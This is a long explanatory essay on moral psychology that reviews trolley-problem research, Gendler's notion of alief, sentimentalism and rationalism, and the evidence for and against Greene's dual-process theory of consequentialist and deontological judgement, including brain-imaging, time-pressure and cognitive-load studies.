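# Moral Feelings and Beliefs about Outcomes: How Intuitive Reactions Relate to Consequentialist Reasoning in Humans and in AI

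## What are moral feelings and moral world models, and what would it mean to integrate them?

The trolley problem is a family of imagined emergencies that philosophers and psychologists use to study moral judgement. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead. In Footbridge, the bystander is on a bridge above the track, next to a large man. If the bystander pushes him off, he will die, but his body will stop the trolley before it reaches the five. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several. People judge the two acts differently, even though each would kill one person and save five.

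The largest set of answers comes from *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), which drew on about 70,000 visitors to Moral Machine, a public website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed diverting the trolley and 51% endorsed pushing the man, and diverting had more support than pushing in every country. Because the sample included only people who had answered every scenario, at least 30% of participants in the average country must have endorsed diverting but not pushing. The ordering is more reliable than the percentages, since the participants were volunteers, roughly a third of them young, college-educated men, and 51% is high compared with earlier research, in which most people thought it wrong to push (Kahane, *On the Wrong Track*, 2012).

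The two cases differ in more than scenery. The man's death in Footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the worker's death in Switch is a foreseeable side effect. Pushing also takes personal force. Awad and colleagues included a third case, Loop, in which the diverted trolley hits a worker whose body stops it, so that his death does the saving but nobody lays hands on him. Endorsement there averaged 72%, which puts most of the drop between Loop and Footbridge. (Loop does not separate the two factors cleanly, since many people find it hard to say whether the worker's death is intended or only foreseen.)

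Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man believes that the same number of people would die in both cases. Something else explains the different verdicts, and feeling is an obvious candidate, because pushing a man to his death is horrible to imagine in a way that pulling a lever is not. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists study how closely such feelings are connected to beliefs about outcomes. The question now also applies to AI systems, because developers train them partly on people's judgements.

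### Feelings, world models and verdicts

A moral feeling is a quick evaluative reaction to an act or situation, such as aversion, guilt, anger or compassion, which a person has before or without explicit reasoning. It is both quick and emotionally charged, but a mental process can be one without the other. May and Kumar (2018), in *Moral Reasoning and Emotion*, count a process as emotional if it involves states with a positive or negative charge, and as reasoning if it forms new beliefs from existing ones. On those definitions, reasoning can be fast and unconscious. Kahane notes that a speaker's sense that a sentence is ungrammatical is automatic but hardly emotional, while the feeling of being torn between two options arises only when someone is deliberating hard.

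A moral world model is a person's or system's explicit beliefs about what would follow from each available act, for whom, and how good or bad that would be. In the Footbridge case, these beliefs are that pushing the man would kill him and save five workers, that not pushing him would mean he lives and the five die, and that five deaths are worse than one. The last belief is an evaluation, so a moral world model includes value judgments as well as predictions. These beliefs can be false, and two people with the same feelings can hold quite different ones.

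A consequentialist judgement is based on an act's expected outcomes. For example, someone might judge that it is right to push a man to his death to save five others, because one death is better than five. A deontological judgement is based on rules, duties or rights, whatever the outcome, such as the judgement that pushing him is wrong because nobody may kill a man to make use of his body. Much of the psychology literature calls consequentialist judgements "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. That label can mislead, since a person may favour saving five over one without holding any such theory.

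Consequentialism and deontology are theories about what makes acts right, not about how people reach moral judgments, and Kahane's paper is largely a warning against confusing the two. A member of a hospital ethics committee might spend an afternoon working out that a proposed transplant is wrong, starting from the principle that doctors may not use one patient merely as a means to help another. That conclusion is deontological, but it came from slow reasoning. A lifeguard who sees two swimmers in trouble on the left and one on the right, and swims left before thinking about it, has acted on an intuitive consequentialist judgment.

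The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* distinguishes how a mind produces a judgement from whether the judgement is rational. It compares moral judgement to simple arithmetic, much of which people do unconsciously without being any less rational. Calling a moral judgement a gut reaction is therefore not by itself a criticism of it.

### Three tests of integration

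Integration is the degree to which moral feelings and beliefs about outcomes inform each other and the final judgement. It is easier to understand as three separate tests, which can all be illustrated with one example. Suppose a woman wakes with a cough on the morning of a meeting. She feels guilty at the thought of coughing in a room full of colleagues. She also believes that a few of them would probably catch her cold, and that without her the meeting would go badly for a client who really needs it to go well. These are her beliefs about outcomes.

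She passes the test of combination if both her guilt and the outcomes she expects affect her verdict on whether to go in. One way to find out is to vary each while holding the other fixed. In one case, she expects the same infections, but the person in the next chair is a close friend, so she feels more guilt. In the other, she feels the same guilt, but the client could manage by phone. If her verdict changes in both cases, both factors affect it. She fails the test if she decides by guilt alone or by expected outcomes alone.

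A verdict can shift without any change in the believed outcomes and without any obvious moral feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. Participants preferred the certain option three to one. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, the preference almost exactly reversed. So a shift that the outcomes cannot explain is only weak evidence that a feeling caused it.

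The feeling also has to be about the act. May and Kumar distinguish integral emotions, which the act itself provokes, from incidental ones, which come from something else, such as a bad smell in the room. According to May and Kumar, a later meta-analysis supports critics who called the effect of incidental disgust slight and inconsistent, although several well-known experiments had seemed to show that a dirty desk or a foul odour makes people judge more harshly. Even a large effect would not have counted as integration, because a feeling unrelated to the act would have been distorting the judgment.

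The test for updating is whether the woman's guilt fades when the doctor tells her that her cough is hay fever, which isn't contagious. She fails if she believes the doctor completely but still feels guilty every time she coughs in the lift.

The belief does have to change, though, and it can be hard to establish that it has. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave people a story about a brother and sister who have sex, taking extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants condemned it and mentioned birth defects. When reminded of the precautions, they still condemned it but said they could not explain why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. They may have seemed not to update because they still believed, quite reasonably, that siblings who do this run a large risk of emotional damage, whatever the story stipulated. If so, the belief that mattered never changed, and we can't infer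 anything about updating from their unchanged feelings or verdicts.

Scaling tests whether her guilt grows with the harm she believes she would do. In the version where she has an infectious cough, she passes if she would feel guiltier about attending a conference of three hundred people, where she expects to infect many more, than a meeting of three. It is less clear how much guiltier she should feel. People may be unable to feel a hundred times as guilty, so the same person could pass a modest standard (feeling increases with believed harm) and fail a strict one (feeling is proportional to believed harm).

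A feeling can pass one test and fail another. Her guilt might vanish when she learns she has hay fever, yet be just as strong with three people in the room as with three hundred. A colleague's guilt might rise with every extra person in the room but persist after the diagnosis. Someone else's guilt might update and scale well but play no part in what he decides, because he always follows the office rule that people who cough stay at home.

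Feelings can also differ when the believed outcomes are the same. The philosopher Peter Singer's best-known example, which May and Kumar discuss, is a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would feel guilty at the prospect of walking past the child to avoid ruining a suit. Few people feel the same about not donating to save a starving child abroad, although they may accept that in both cases a life is at stake and helping would cost them little. The prospect of not helping at the pond still provokes guilt when Singer adds several other people standing around doing nothing, so the difference isn't explained by the passer-by being the only person who can help. The weaker feeling about the distant child may be a mistake, or it may be a response to some other difference between the cases.

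### Alief

The philosopher Tamar Gendler uses the word "alief" for reactions that fail to update. Her central example in *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim, some 4,000 feet above the floor. People who walk out to the middle believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, but many are still frightened. Gendler says that they believe the walkway is safe but have an alief with roughly the opposite content: a long way down, not safe, get off. An alief is a cluster of linked elements, typically a representation (a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and a readied movement (backing away). Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets it off. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes alief more simply as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular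 way.

Gendler rejects two explanations that would make the new word unnecessary, namely that the walkers have some doubt about the glass or that they have lost track of the fact that it is solid. She argues that they are not gambling on a small risk, and that anyone who forgot the floor was solid would do something more dramatic than hesitate. She also cites an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, whose participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles and then labelled the bottles themselves, one as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". People were reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened from the second bottle, although less so than in an earlier study with a plain cyanide label. The word "cyanide" apparently made them reluctant even though they believed the bottle held sugar and had read that it held no poison, so neither belief nor imagination explains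 their reluctance very well.

Most of Gendler's cases concern fear or disgust, but one comes close to a moral feeling. Rozin's participants threw darts less accurately at photographs of people they liked than at neutral faces, though none of them thought a dart in a photograph could hurt anyone. As with the woman in the lift, the response depends on how the act looks and feels, and it persists even though the person believes the act is harmless.

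Aliefs are not necessarily errors. Stepping onto a wooden porch also triggers an alief, which agrees with the belief that the porch is solid. But a feeling can match a belief without depending on it, and we can only tell by changing the belief and seeing whether the feeling changes too. Even an alief that persists against a belief doesn't necessarily control what a person does. Gendler imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a glass bridge, and thinks she would cross but still shudder. She would act on her belief that the bridge is safe, but her feeling would not update to match it.

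Gendler does think something is wrong when belief and alief diverge. People cannot drop an alief at will, but habit can change it, and someone who crosses the glass often enough may stop hesitating. Moral feelings sometimes seem to follow beliefs just as slowly. May and Kumar cite research on people who gave up meat for moral reasons and came to find it disgusting, though they apparently had not been unusually prone to disgust before. Americans likewise grew more disgusted by smoking after they learned of its harms and began to condemn it. As May and Kumar concede, anger at tobacco companies may have contributed to that condemnation, so the smoking case does not isolate the effect of belief. Still, a person who fails the updating test in the doctor's surgery might pass it a year later.

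### Sentimentalism, rationalism and dual-process theory

Sentimentalists hold that emotion is essential to moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) treats several versions of this view as logically independent: that emotions explain why people make the moral judgements they do, that the judgements consist at least partly of emotions or are about them, that moral facts depend on emotional responses, and that moral justification ultimately rests on emotions. The first claim bears most directly on integration. David Hume, in the eighteenth century, argued that people approve of a character trait because they share, through sympathy, in the pleasure it brings to others. In Haidt's modern version, a quick feeling produces the judgement, and reasoning mostly defends it afterwards. Hume's account leaves much more room for beliefs about outcomes, because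 sympathy responds to a trait's effects on people. He also thought that people correct their sympathies for a bias towards those close to them. A sentimentalist can therefore expect moral feelings to be either well or poorly integrated with a world model.

Rationalists hold that moral judgement can rest on reasoning alone. Immanuel Kant, the most famous rationalist, argued that a person can reach a moral belief by reasoning from principles that state one's duties. He was a deontologist, so his example shows that the dispute about whether moral judgement depends on emotion has little to do with the dispute about whether outcomes determine what is right. In psychology the leading rationalist was Lawrence Kohlberg, who in the 1970s gave boys and young men moral dilemmas and graded the reasons they offered. He assumed that reasoning had produced their answers. Rationalists can accept that people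 have feelings when they make moral judgements. The feeling may come after the judgement or accompany it without affecting it, and the reasoning may be too quick for the person to notice. May and Kumar reviewed the experiments and found less direct support for sentimentalism than its reputation suggests. They advise against extreme versions of either view.

Dual-process theory, in its simplest form, is the view that automatic reactions and controlled reasoning both produce moral judgements and can conflict. Automatic processes are fast, effortless and unconscious, while controlled ones are slower, effortful and conscious. The most influential version is the psychologist Joshua Greene's. As Kahane summarises it, automatic processing generates deontological judgements and controlled processing generates utilitarian ones. In Footbridge, this means that the automatic response is that the push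 is wrong, while controlled reasoning involves comparing five lives with one. Greene also describes the automatic response as emotional, but Kahane treats that as a separate claim, since a process can be automatic without involving emotion.

The two claims can be true or false independently, and each concerns what causes a judgement. Someone might recoil from pushing the man and then spend ten minutes constructing a defence of that reaction. The defence takes controlled thought, but on Greene's model the recoil produced the verdict. Kahane also distinguishes a modest version, which covers only trolley-like cases, from a grand version, which covers deontological and utilitarian judgements in general. Greene intends the grand version. Both versions leave open how well feeling and belief are integrated, because when the two processes conflict, one might overrule the other or the verdict might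 give weight to both.

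## Do gut reactions and reasoning about outcomes come from separate processes?

Greene's dual-process theory links automatic reactions to deontological judgements and controlled reasoning to consequentialist ones. A mind could have both processes without these links. For example, someone might feel an instant pull towards saving the larger group, or reach a rule-based judgement only after an hour's thought.

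Researchers have tested the theory by scanning people's brains, timing their answers, and hurrying or distracting them while they judge dilemmas. Some of these studies compare types of dilemma, such as Switch and Footbridge, while others compare types of answer to the same dilemma. If Footbridge provokes more emotion than Switch, that may help explain why fewer people would push the man than divert the trolley. But to find out whether the people who refuse to push are reacting emotionally while the people who agree are calculating, researchers have to compare the refusals with the agreements.

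### The first brain scans

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that emotion explains why people judge Switch and Footbridge differently. They ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Inside the scanner, each student read 60 dilemmas and pressed a button to judge each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

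Some of the dilemmas had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously harm a particular person or group and the harm would not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the man off the bridge and stealing one person's organs to save five both count as personal. They called all other moral dilemmas "impersonal", including Switch and a case about keeping the money in a lost wallet.

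As predicted, personal dilemmas produced more activity than the other kinds in three areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion (the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus). Parts of the parietal lobe associated with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, were less active. A follow-up with five participants suggested that emotional vocabulary did not explain the activity in the medial frontal gyrus, since reading emotional words alone did not produce it. These results distinguish types of dilemma, but a set that includes organ theft differs from one that includes a lost wallet in many ways besides how personal the act is.

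The response times, from the nine students in the second experiment, did compare types of answer. Greene and colleagues based their prediction on the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green. If people react automatically against pushing the man, anyone who approves of pushing has to answer against that reaction and should take longer. The students took longer to answer "appropriate" than "inappropriate" in personal dilemmas, but there was no significant difference in the other dilemmas. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the emotional response influences the judgement rather than merely accompanying it.

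McGuire, Langdon and colleagues reanalysed these times in 2009 and showed that the difference was an artefact. The personal set included several cases in which the harm would bring no compelling benefit to anyone else, and people rejected those quickly. Suppose that in the real dilemmas, where the harm would save lives, both answers take six seconds on average, and ten of the answers are "inappropriate". Adding five three-second refusals from the other cases lowers the average for "inappropriate" to five seconds. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at the real dilemmas, the difference disappeared.

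Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted the reanalysis but denied that it refuted the theory. He had needed two large sets of dilemmas because fMRI data are too noisy to compare just two cases, and he had divided them into personal and impersonal by guessing which features provoke emotion. The dual-process theory could be right even if that guess was completely wrong. That is fair, but McGuire's result concerned people's answers, and it removed the only evidence in the 2001 study that distinguished refusing from approving. Greene agreed that this challenged the theory but argued that later studies had met the challenge, including studies of individual differences and of neurological patients. He and his colleagues had run two of the experiments he cited.

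### Comparing answers to the same dilemma

The earlier of the two was another scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, 2004). It examined difficult personal dilemmas, identified by response times. In the crying baby dilemma, a typical hard case from Greene's collection, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of people in hiding, including a baby, unless someone smothers the baby. Participants had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that researchers associate with cognitive control, when they approved of the harm than when they disapproved. Greene had predicted this, and because the result holds within personal dilemmas, it does not depend on how he drew the line between personal and impersonal ones. But a scan can show only that the activity and the verdict occur together. The activity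 might produce the consequentialist verdict, or it might reflect the discomfort of having reached it.

Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, therefore tried to interfere with the reasoning itself. Participants judged hard personal dilemmas while digits scrolled below the text, and in one condition they also had to press a key whenever a 5 appeared. This kind of distraction, called cognitive load, should hinder controlled reasoning and leave automatic reactions alone. Participants under load took longer to give consequentialist answers, while their deontological answers were, if anything, slightly faster. This difference is good evidence for separate processes, because a distraction that slowed both kinds of answer equally would not distinguish between them.

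Kahane points out, however, that load did not make consequentialist answers less frequent. According to Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, the prediction had been that such answers would become slower, less frequent, or both, so either result alone would have counted as support. The lack of change in frequency is a problem for the theory, because people without enough attention to reason should sometimes fall back on the automatic answer. It doesn't refute the theory, though, since participants may have compensated for the distraction by taking more time. The experiment shows that some part of reaching a consequentialist answer in these dilemmas requires attention, but not that this part is a calculation of outcomes.

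If consequentialist judgements take more work, they should take longer, but they had not in McGuire's reanalysis. To explain this, Greene went back to the load experiment and divided the participants by how often they gave consequentialist answers. Without load, participants who often gave consequentialist answers gave them faster than they gave other answers, while those who rarely gave them were slower to do so. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up the first group. Put more simply, people were faster at giving whichever kind of answer they usually gave. But load still slowed consequentialist answers in both groups, so habit cannot be the whole explanation.

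### Consequentialist or just counterintuitive?

Kahane thinks Greene's experiments don't separate the content of a judgement from how intuitive it is. In Footbridge, approving of the push is consequentialist and, to most people, counterintuitive, while refusing to push is deontological and intuitive. If researchers find more effort or conflict behind the first answer, they can't tell whether that is because it is consequentialist or because it is counterintuitive.

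Cases that reverse the pairing would help distinguish the two explanations. Kahane takes one from Kant, who held that we must not lie even to prevent a murder. Most people think it obvious that we should lie, so the consequentialist answer is intuitive here and a person would have to go against intuition to reach the deontological one. On Greene's theory, refusing to lie should involve very different mental processes from approving of the push, but if Kahane is right, the processes should be similar.

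Kahane and his colleagues tested this with dilemmas of both kinds. They first asked 18 people for their unreflective judgements and counted an answer as intuitive if at least 13 of them gave it. A separate group then judged the dilemmas in a scanner. Approving of the push and refusing to lie produced very similar patterns of brain activity when each was compared with the intuitive answer. Almost all of the difference in brain activity between answers was associated with whether they were intuitive, and very little with their content.

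The experiment produced evidence against Greene's theory, but it only partly supported Kahane's own, which links intuitive judgements to automatic processing and counterintuitive ones to controlled processing. Participants found the counterintuitive answers more difficult but did not take longer to give them. These answers also came with no extra activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, even in the comparison closest to the one Greene made in 2004. The extra activity was in a part of the anterior cingulate cortex that other researchers have connected with emotional conflict and with guilt. Kahane claims only "qualified support" for a general link between counterintuitive judgements and controlled processing.

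Greene could reply that someone who refuses to lie to a murderer just has an unusually strong aversion to lying. The refusal would then be automatic, as the theory requires, and wouldn't involve overcoming an intuition. Defenders of the original link between reflection and consequentialist judgement have also run experiments on lies told for the greater good, and they report finding the link there as well as in cases of physical harm. So the dispute over lying remains open. Greene also told Kahane privately that he had meant to make the more general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgement. Kahane answers that the theory would then have little to do with consequentialism in particular, because rejecting any strong intuition may take effort.

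Kahane also suggests that people who approve of pushing in Footbridge are usually weighing a reason to save lives against a reason not to kill, and that some of them find the reason to save lives stronger. This weighing would explain why their judgment takes effort. The effort can hardly come from working out that five is more than one, since everyone who hears the story can do that, including those who refuse to push.

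Even if most people who approve of the push have thought hard about it, it doesn't follow that thinking hard leads people to approve. Suppose that out of a hundred people, 80 reject the push immediately and 20 deliberate. Of those 20, eight approve and 12 return to their first reaction and reject it. Everyone who approves has deliberated, compared with only 12 of the 92 who reject the push, so a researcher would find a strong association between deliberation and consequentialist answers, even though most of those who deliberated rejected the push. Kahane argues that studies like Greene's can't rule this out.

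### Hurried and distracted answers

A better test is to assign people at random to conditions that allow or prevent reflection, and compare their answers. If controlled reasoning produces consequentialist judgements, people who are rushed should make fewer of them. Suter and Hertwig found this in 2011, but only in dilemmas where someone uses personal force to inflict intended harm. Greene would expect the strongest automatic reactions in those dilemmas, so the result seemed to support his theory.

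Cummins and Cummins (2012), in *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, noted that Suter and Hertwig had not fully controlled how long participants spent reading. "Yes" was also always the consequentialist answer, so people under pressure might have preferred to say "no". Cummins and Cummins gave 189 students 20 dilemmas in scrolling text that set the reading speed. Some students could take as long as they liked to decide. Others had about four and a half seconds, then were told to respond immediately and given two more seconds. The time limit again reduced the share of consequentialist answers. In a second experiment, some participants were asked whether it would be appropriate to refuse to act, which made "no" the consequentialist answer, and the time limit still reduced consequentialist answers.

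The response times fit the theory less well. Conflict between two processes should slow people down, and on Greene's account conflict should be greatest when an act involves both personal force and intended harm. But the students with unlimited time took an average of 3.1 seconds to decide about Footbridge, which has both features, and 7.7 seconds to decide about a dilemma with neither. In that dilemma, redirecting toxic fumes would save three hospital patients but kill the participant's best friend. Greene could reply that the automatic reaction to Footbridge is usually strong enough to leave little conflict. The best-friend case still shows that a dilemma can be hard without personal force.

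The effect of time pressure is no clearer in larger samples. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people answered a set of dilemmas under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave consequentialist answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one Greene's theory predicts. A smaller experiment in the same paper compared 143 people under cognitive load with 168 who were not, and also found no significant effect.

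Other load experiments support Greene's view. In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) list several in which a distracting task, or electrical or magnetic stimulation of the brain, made people slower or less likely to give consequentialist answers, and one with conflicting results. They also cite Trémolière and Bonnefon, who found that people give more consequentialist answers when the number saved is very large relative to the number killed. Trémolière and Bonnefon think that a better ratio makes the answer easier to reach. If so, the effort a consequentialist judgement takes depends on how much good the act would do.

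Because the results are so mixed, a pooled estimate is more useful than any one experiment. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined 68 published results from 14,003 participants. Besides load and time limits, he included experiments that first wore down participants' self-control with a tiring task ("ego depletion") and experiments that encouraged them to rely on either intuition or reflection ("induction"). The overall effect was in the direction Greene predicted but was not statistically significant. There could still be a small real effect, but journals tend to prefer positive results, so the published literature is more likely to exaggerate an effect than to hide one. Rehren's estimate makes it unlikely that people generally need to reflect before they can reach a consequentialist verdict.

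Evidence from differences between people is no clearer. People who enjoy effortful thinking, and those with more working memory, tend to give more consequentialist answers. But Kahane (2014), in *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality*, points out that the working-memory result came only from dilemmas in which the victim would die anyway, where many deontologists would also accept the killing. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) pooled three studies with 675 participants and found no association between intelligence and consequentialist judgement (a correlation of −0.02).

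### First answers and second thoughts

Comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show whether any particular person changed their mind. If someone approves of pushing after a minute's reflection, Greene's theory, as psychologists have usually understood it, implies that this person's first reaction was against pushing and that deliberation corrected it.

In the four studies of *The intuitive greater good* (2019), Bago and De Neys tested the corrective account by asking participants to answer each dilemma twice. Participants first answered under time pressure and cognitive load, which should have left little opportunity for deliberation. Then they could reflect and answer again. If the corrective account is right, people who finish with a consequentialist answer should mostly begin with a deontological one. Bago and De Neys concluded that the account needs revising, because people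 can favour the greater good from the start, without deliberate correction.

Their method also has weaknesses. Participants need enough time to understand a dilemma, and some may use part of that time to reason about it. People who have seen the trolley problem before may already have an answer, so their "intuition" may come from earlier deliberation. This second possibility is a problem only for a theory about where judgements originally come from. If consequentialist verdicts can become automatic with practice, the speed of a judgement is a poor guide to whether it is consequentialist.

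Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, reported evidence that even people who give deontological answers are intuitively sensitive to the consequentialist side of the dilemma. If so, a person considering Footbridge may have two quick responses, one against killing the man and one in favour of saving the five. The verdict would then depend on which response is stronger, and deliberation might only confirm it.

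### How much of the work does emotion do?

Greene claims that gut reactions to moral dilemmas are emotional as well as automatic. Time pressure and cognitive load can test whether they are automatic, but an automatic response need not be emotional. Horne and Powell tried to measure how much difference emotion makes in *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?* (2016). They first asked people to rate the dilemmas in Greene's original collection. The personal dilemmas, which included decapitation and smothered babies, were rated as more harmful and more graphically described than the impersonal ones, which included votes on environmental policy. Some of the extra emotion that earlier researchers had found in response to personal dilemmas may therefore have been a reaction to gore.

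The main experiment used eight pairs of dilemmas that raters had found similarly harmful and graphic. In one pair, a fire on a space station will kill the crew unless a module loses its oxygen, and an astronaut is in the way. The personal version involves pushing him back into the module, while the impersonal version involves pressing a switch that seals the door before he reaches it. The analysis included 616 participants, who each read one dilemma and rated the act on a six-point scale from "completely inappropriate" to "completely appropriate". Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their current emotions before and after reading.

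The dilemmas upset people whether or not they involved pushing. The personal versions were slightly more upsetting, but the gap was much smaller than in the original collection. The gap in moral judgements did not shrink to match, and participants still gave personal acts a lower average rating (2.98) than impersonal ones (3.75). Increases in hostility, which covers anger and disgust, went with harsher judgements, but the correlation was only −0.11. Guilt had no detectable relation to the judgements. Horne and Powell estimated that about 0.03 of a point of the effect of personal force passed through hostility and 0.72 of a point did not, so anger and disgust accounted for roughly 4% of the total.

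That figure may understate the contribution of emotion. People may be unable to report the feelings that matter, and asking about feelings just before asking for a verdict could make them discount those feelings. A general mood questionnaire is also an imprecise measure of brief horror at one particular act, and imprecise measurement tends to make such an effect look smaller. Horne and Powell add that people may be guided by how they expect to feel after pushing the man, which the questionnaire did not cover. Still, anyone who thinks felt emotion explains most of the difference between judgments about pushing and about pressing a switch has to explain why people who felt much the same judged so differently.

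Experiments that change people's emotions have not settled whether the two processes are separate. In his reply to McGuire, Greene cites an experiment in which putting people in a good mood led to more consequentialist answers, perhaps because the mood offset their aversion to the harm. Cummins and Cummins found fewer consequentialist answers when participants rated pleasant photographs before deciding. Kahane reports that in one of his studies, a drug that dampens the bodily arousal of emotion made people more deontological, although it should have made them less so if deontological judgments come from emotional reactions.

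### Two processes or two intuitions?

Greene has since partly revised his view. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), a commentary on De Neys, he accepts that there is a compelling case that sacrificial dilemmas do not involve a conflict between a fast process and a slow one. But he argues that they still involve two processes, one emotional and one rational, rather than merely two intuitions, and that the best evidence for this comes from people with brain damage.

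Fast moral judgments do not seem to be inherently deontological, nor slow ones inherently consequentialist. Reflection may make people slightly more likely to give consequentialist answers in dilemmas where saving lives requires doing something horrible, but researchers have not found this effect reliably. Greene and others have used the association between deliberation and consequentialism to argue that consequentialist verdicts deserve more trust. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, objects that deliberate thinking is not correct by definition, so their argument would have needed more support even if the association had been reliable.

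The claim that there are two processes is better supported. Greene admits that a single system could in principle produce the pattern of answers in Switch and Footbridge by giving some weight to how personal the harm is and some to the number of lives saved, so we can't tell from the answers alone whether there is one process or two. Stronger evidence would show that one contribution can be disrupted without affecting the other. The 2008 load experiment provides modest evidence of this kind. The evidence from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a frontal region linked to emotion, is stronger. In one study, they gave about five times as many consequentialist answers as healthy people. Kahane notes that these patients can also give those answers faster than healthy people do, which suggests that the consequentialist process need not be slow.

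Two separate processes can still work together. If Kahane is right that the effort in the Footbridge case goes into weighing a reason to save lives against a reason not to kill, then a person who thinks hard about whether to push is combining their aversion to pushing with the number of lives at stake, whatever they decide.

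## Do answers to trolley problems measure consequentialist reasoning?

Suppose we could score three people, out of ten, on how much they want to save the five workers in Footbridge and how much they recoil from pushing the man. Anna scores 8 for saving and 6 for recoil, so she approves of pushing him. Ben scores 3 and 1, so he also approves. Carla scores 8 and 9, so she disapproves. A researcher who records only "yes" or "no" will count Anna and Ben as equally consequentialist and Carla as less so, even though Carla wants to save the five workers far more than Ben does.

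An answer to a trolley problem shows which motive was stronger, but not how strong either was. The psychologists Gawronski and Conway call this the non-independence of deontological and utilitarian judgements. Every "yes" counts as a point for outcomes and against the rule, so nobody can score high on both. When patients with vmPFC damage approve of more sacrifices than healthy people do, we can't tell from the number of approvals whether they care more about outcomes or recoil less from harm.

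### Callous answers and calculated ones

In *Cold or calculating?*, Wiech, Kahane and colleagues (2013) looked for both explanations in healthy people. Sixteen volunteers in a scanner judged dilemmas in which they could save more people only by killing or seriously harming someone. They had also filled in questionnaires measuring need for cognition, which is a liking for effortful thought, and psychoticism, a personality trait that combines low empathy, aggression and indifference to social norms. Volunteers who scored higher on either trait tended to give more consequentialist answers (correlations of 0.51 and 0.58), but the two traits were almost unrelated to each other (0.07).

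People who liked effortful thought also tended to find consequentialist answers harder to give, while psychoticism was unrelated to difficulty. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region that earlier studies had linked to guilt and empathic concern. Some people seem to approve of the sacrifice because they overcame an aversion to it by thinking it through, and others because they feel little aversion.

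With only sixteen people, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. But Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, found the same pattern in a much larger group. They gave ten hypothetical dilemmas to 208 students, and consequentialist answers correlated with need for cognition (0.23) and with primary psychopathy (0.24), a measure of selfish and callous attitudes. These correlations are less than half the size of the earlier ones. Each trait accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in answers, so neither explains much about why any particular student approved.

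Callousness fits poorly with utilitarianism, which asks people to give everyone's well-being equal weight. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas* (2015), Kahane, Everett and colleagues therefore tested whether people who approve of sacrifices also show impartial concern elsewhere. They measured willingness to give money to people in poor countries, rejection of favouritism towards compatriots, and identification with the whole of humanity. Approval of sacrifice was either unrelated or negatively related to these measures. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), Kahane adds that ordinary people approve of more sacrifices when they would benefit themselves, and that their answers depend on whether the people involved are foreigners or compatriots, strangers or relatives.

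This is good evidence that people who answer "yes" in Footbridge are not necessarily utilitarians, but weaker evidence about whether outcomes influenced their answer. Someone who would sacrifice one foreigner to save five compatriots, but not one compatriot to save five foreigners, is still responding to outcomes while rating some people's deaths as worse than others'. A moral world model can contain partial values like these as well as impartial ones.

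### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues later measured the two attitudes separately with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which they introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2018). People rate its nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four of them, reprinted in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help others. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would provide the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, and include the claims that a person must sacrifice their own leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency, and that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one.

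Trolley problems cover only the instrumental harm half of the scale, and the two halves have different psychological profiles. People with more empathic concern tend to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* also cites studies of people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, a very demanding form of impartial beneficence. These donors had more empathic concern than other people, whereas the students who approved of sacrifices in Bostyn's dilemmas had slightly less.

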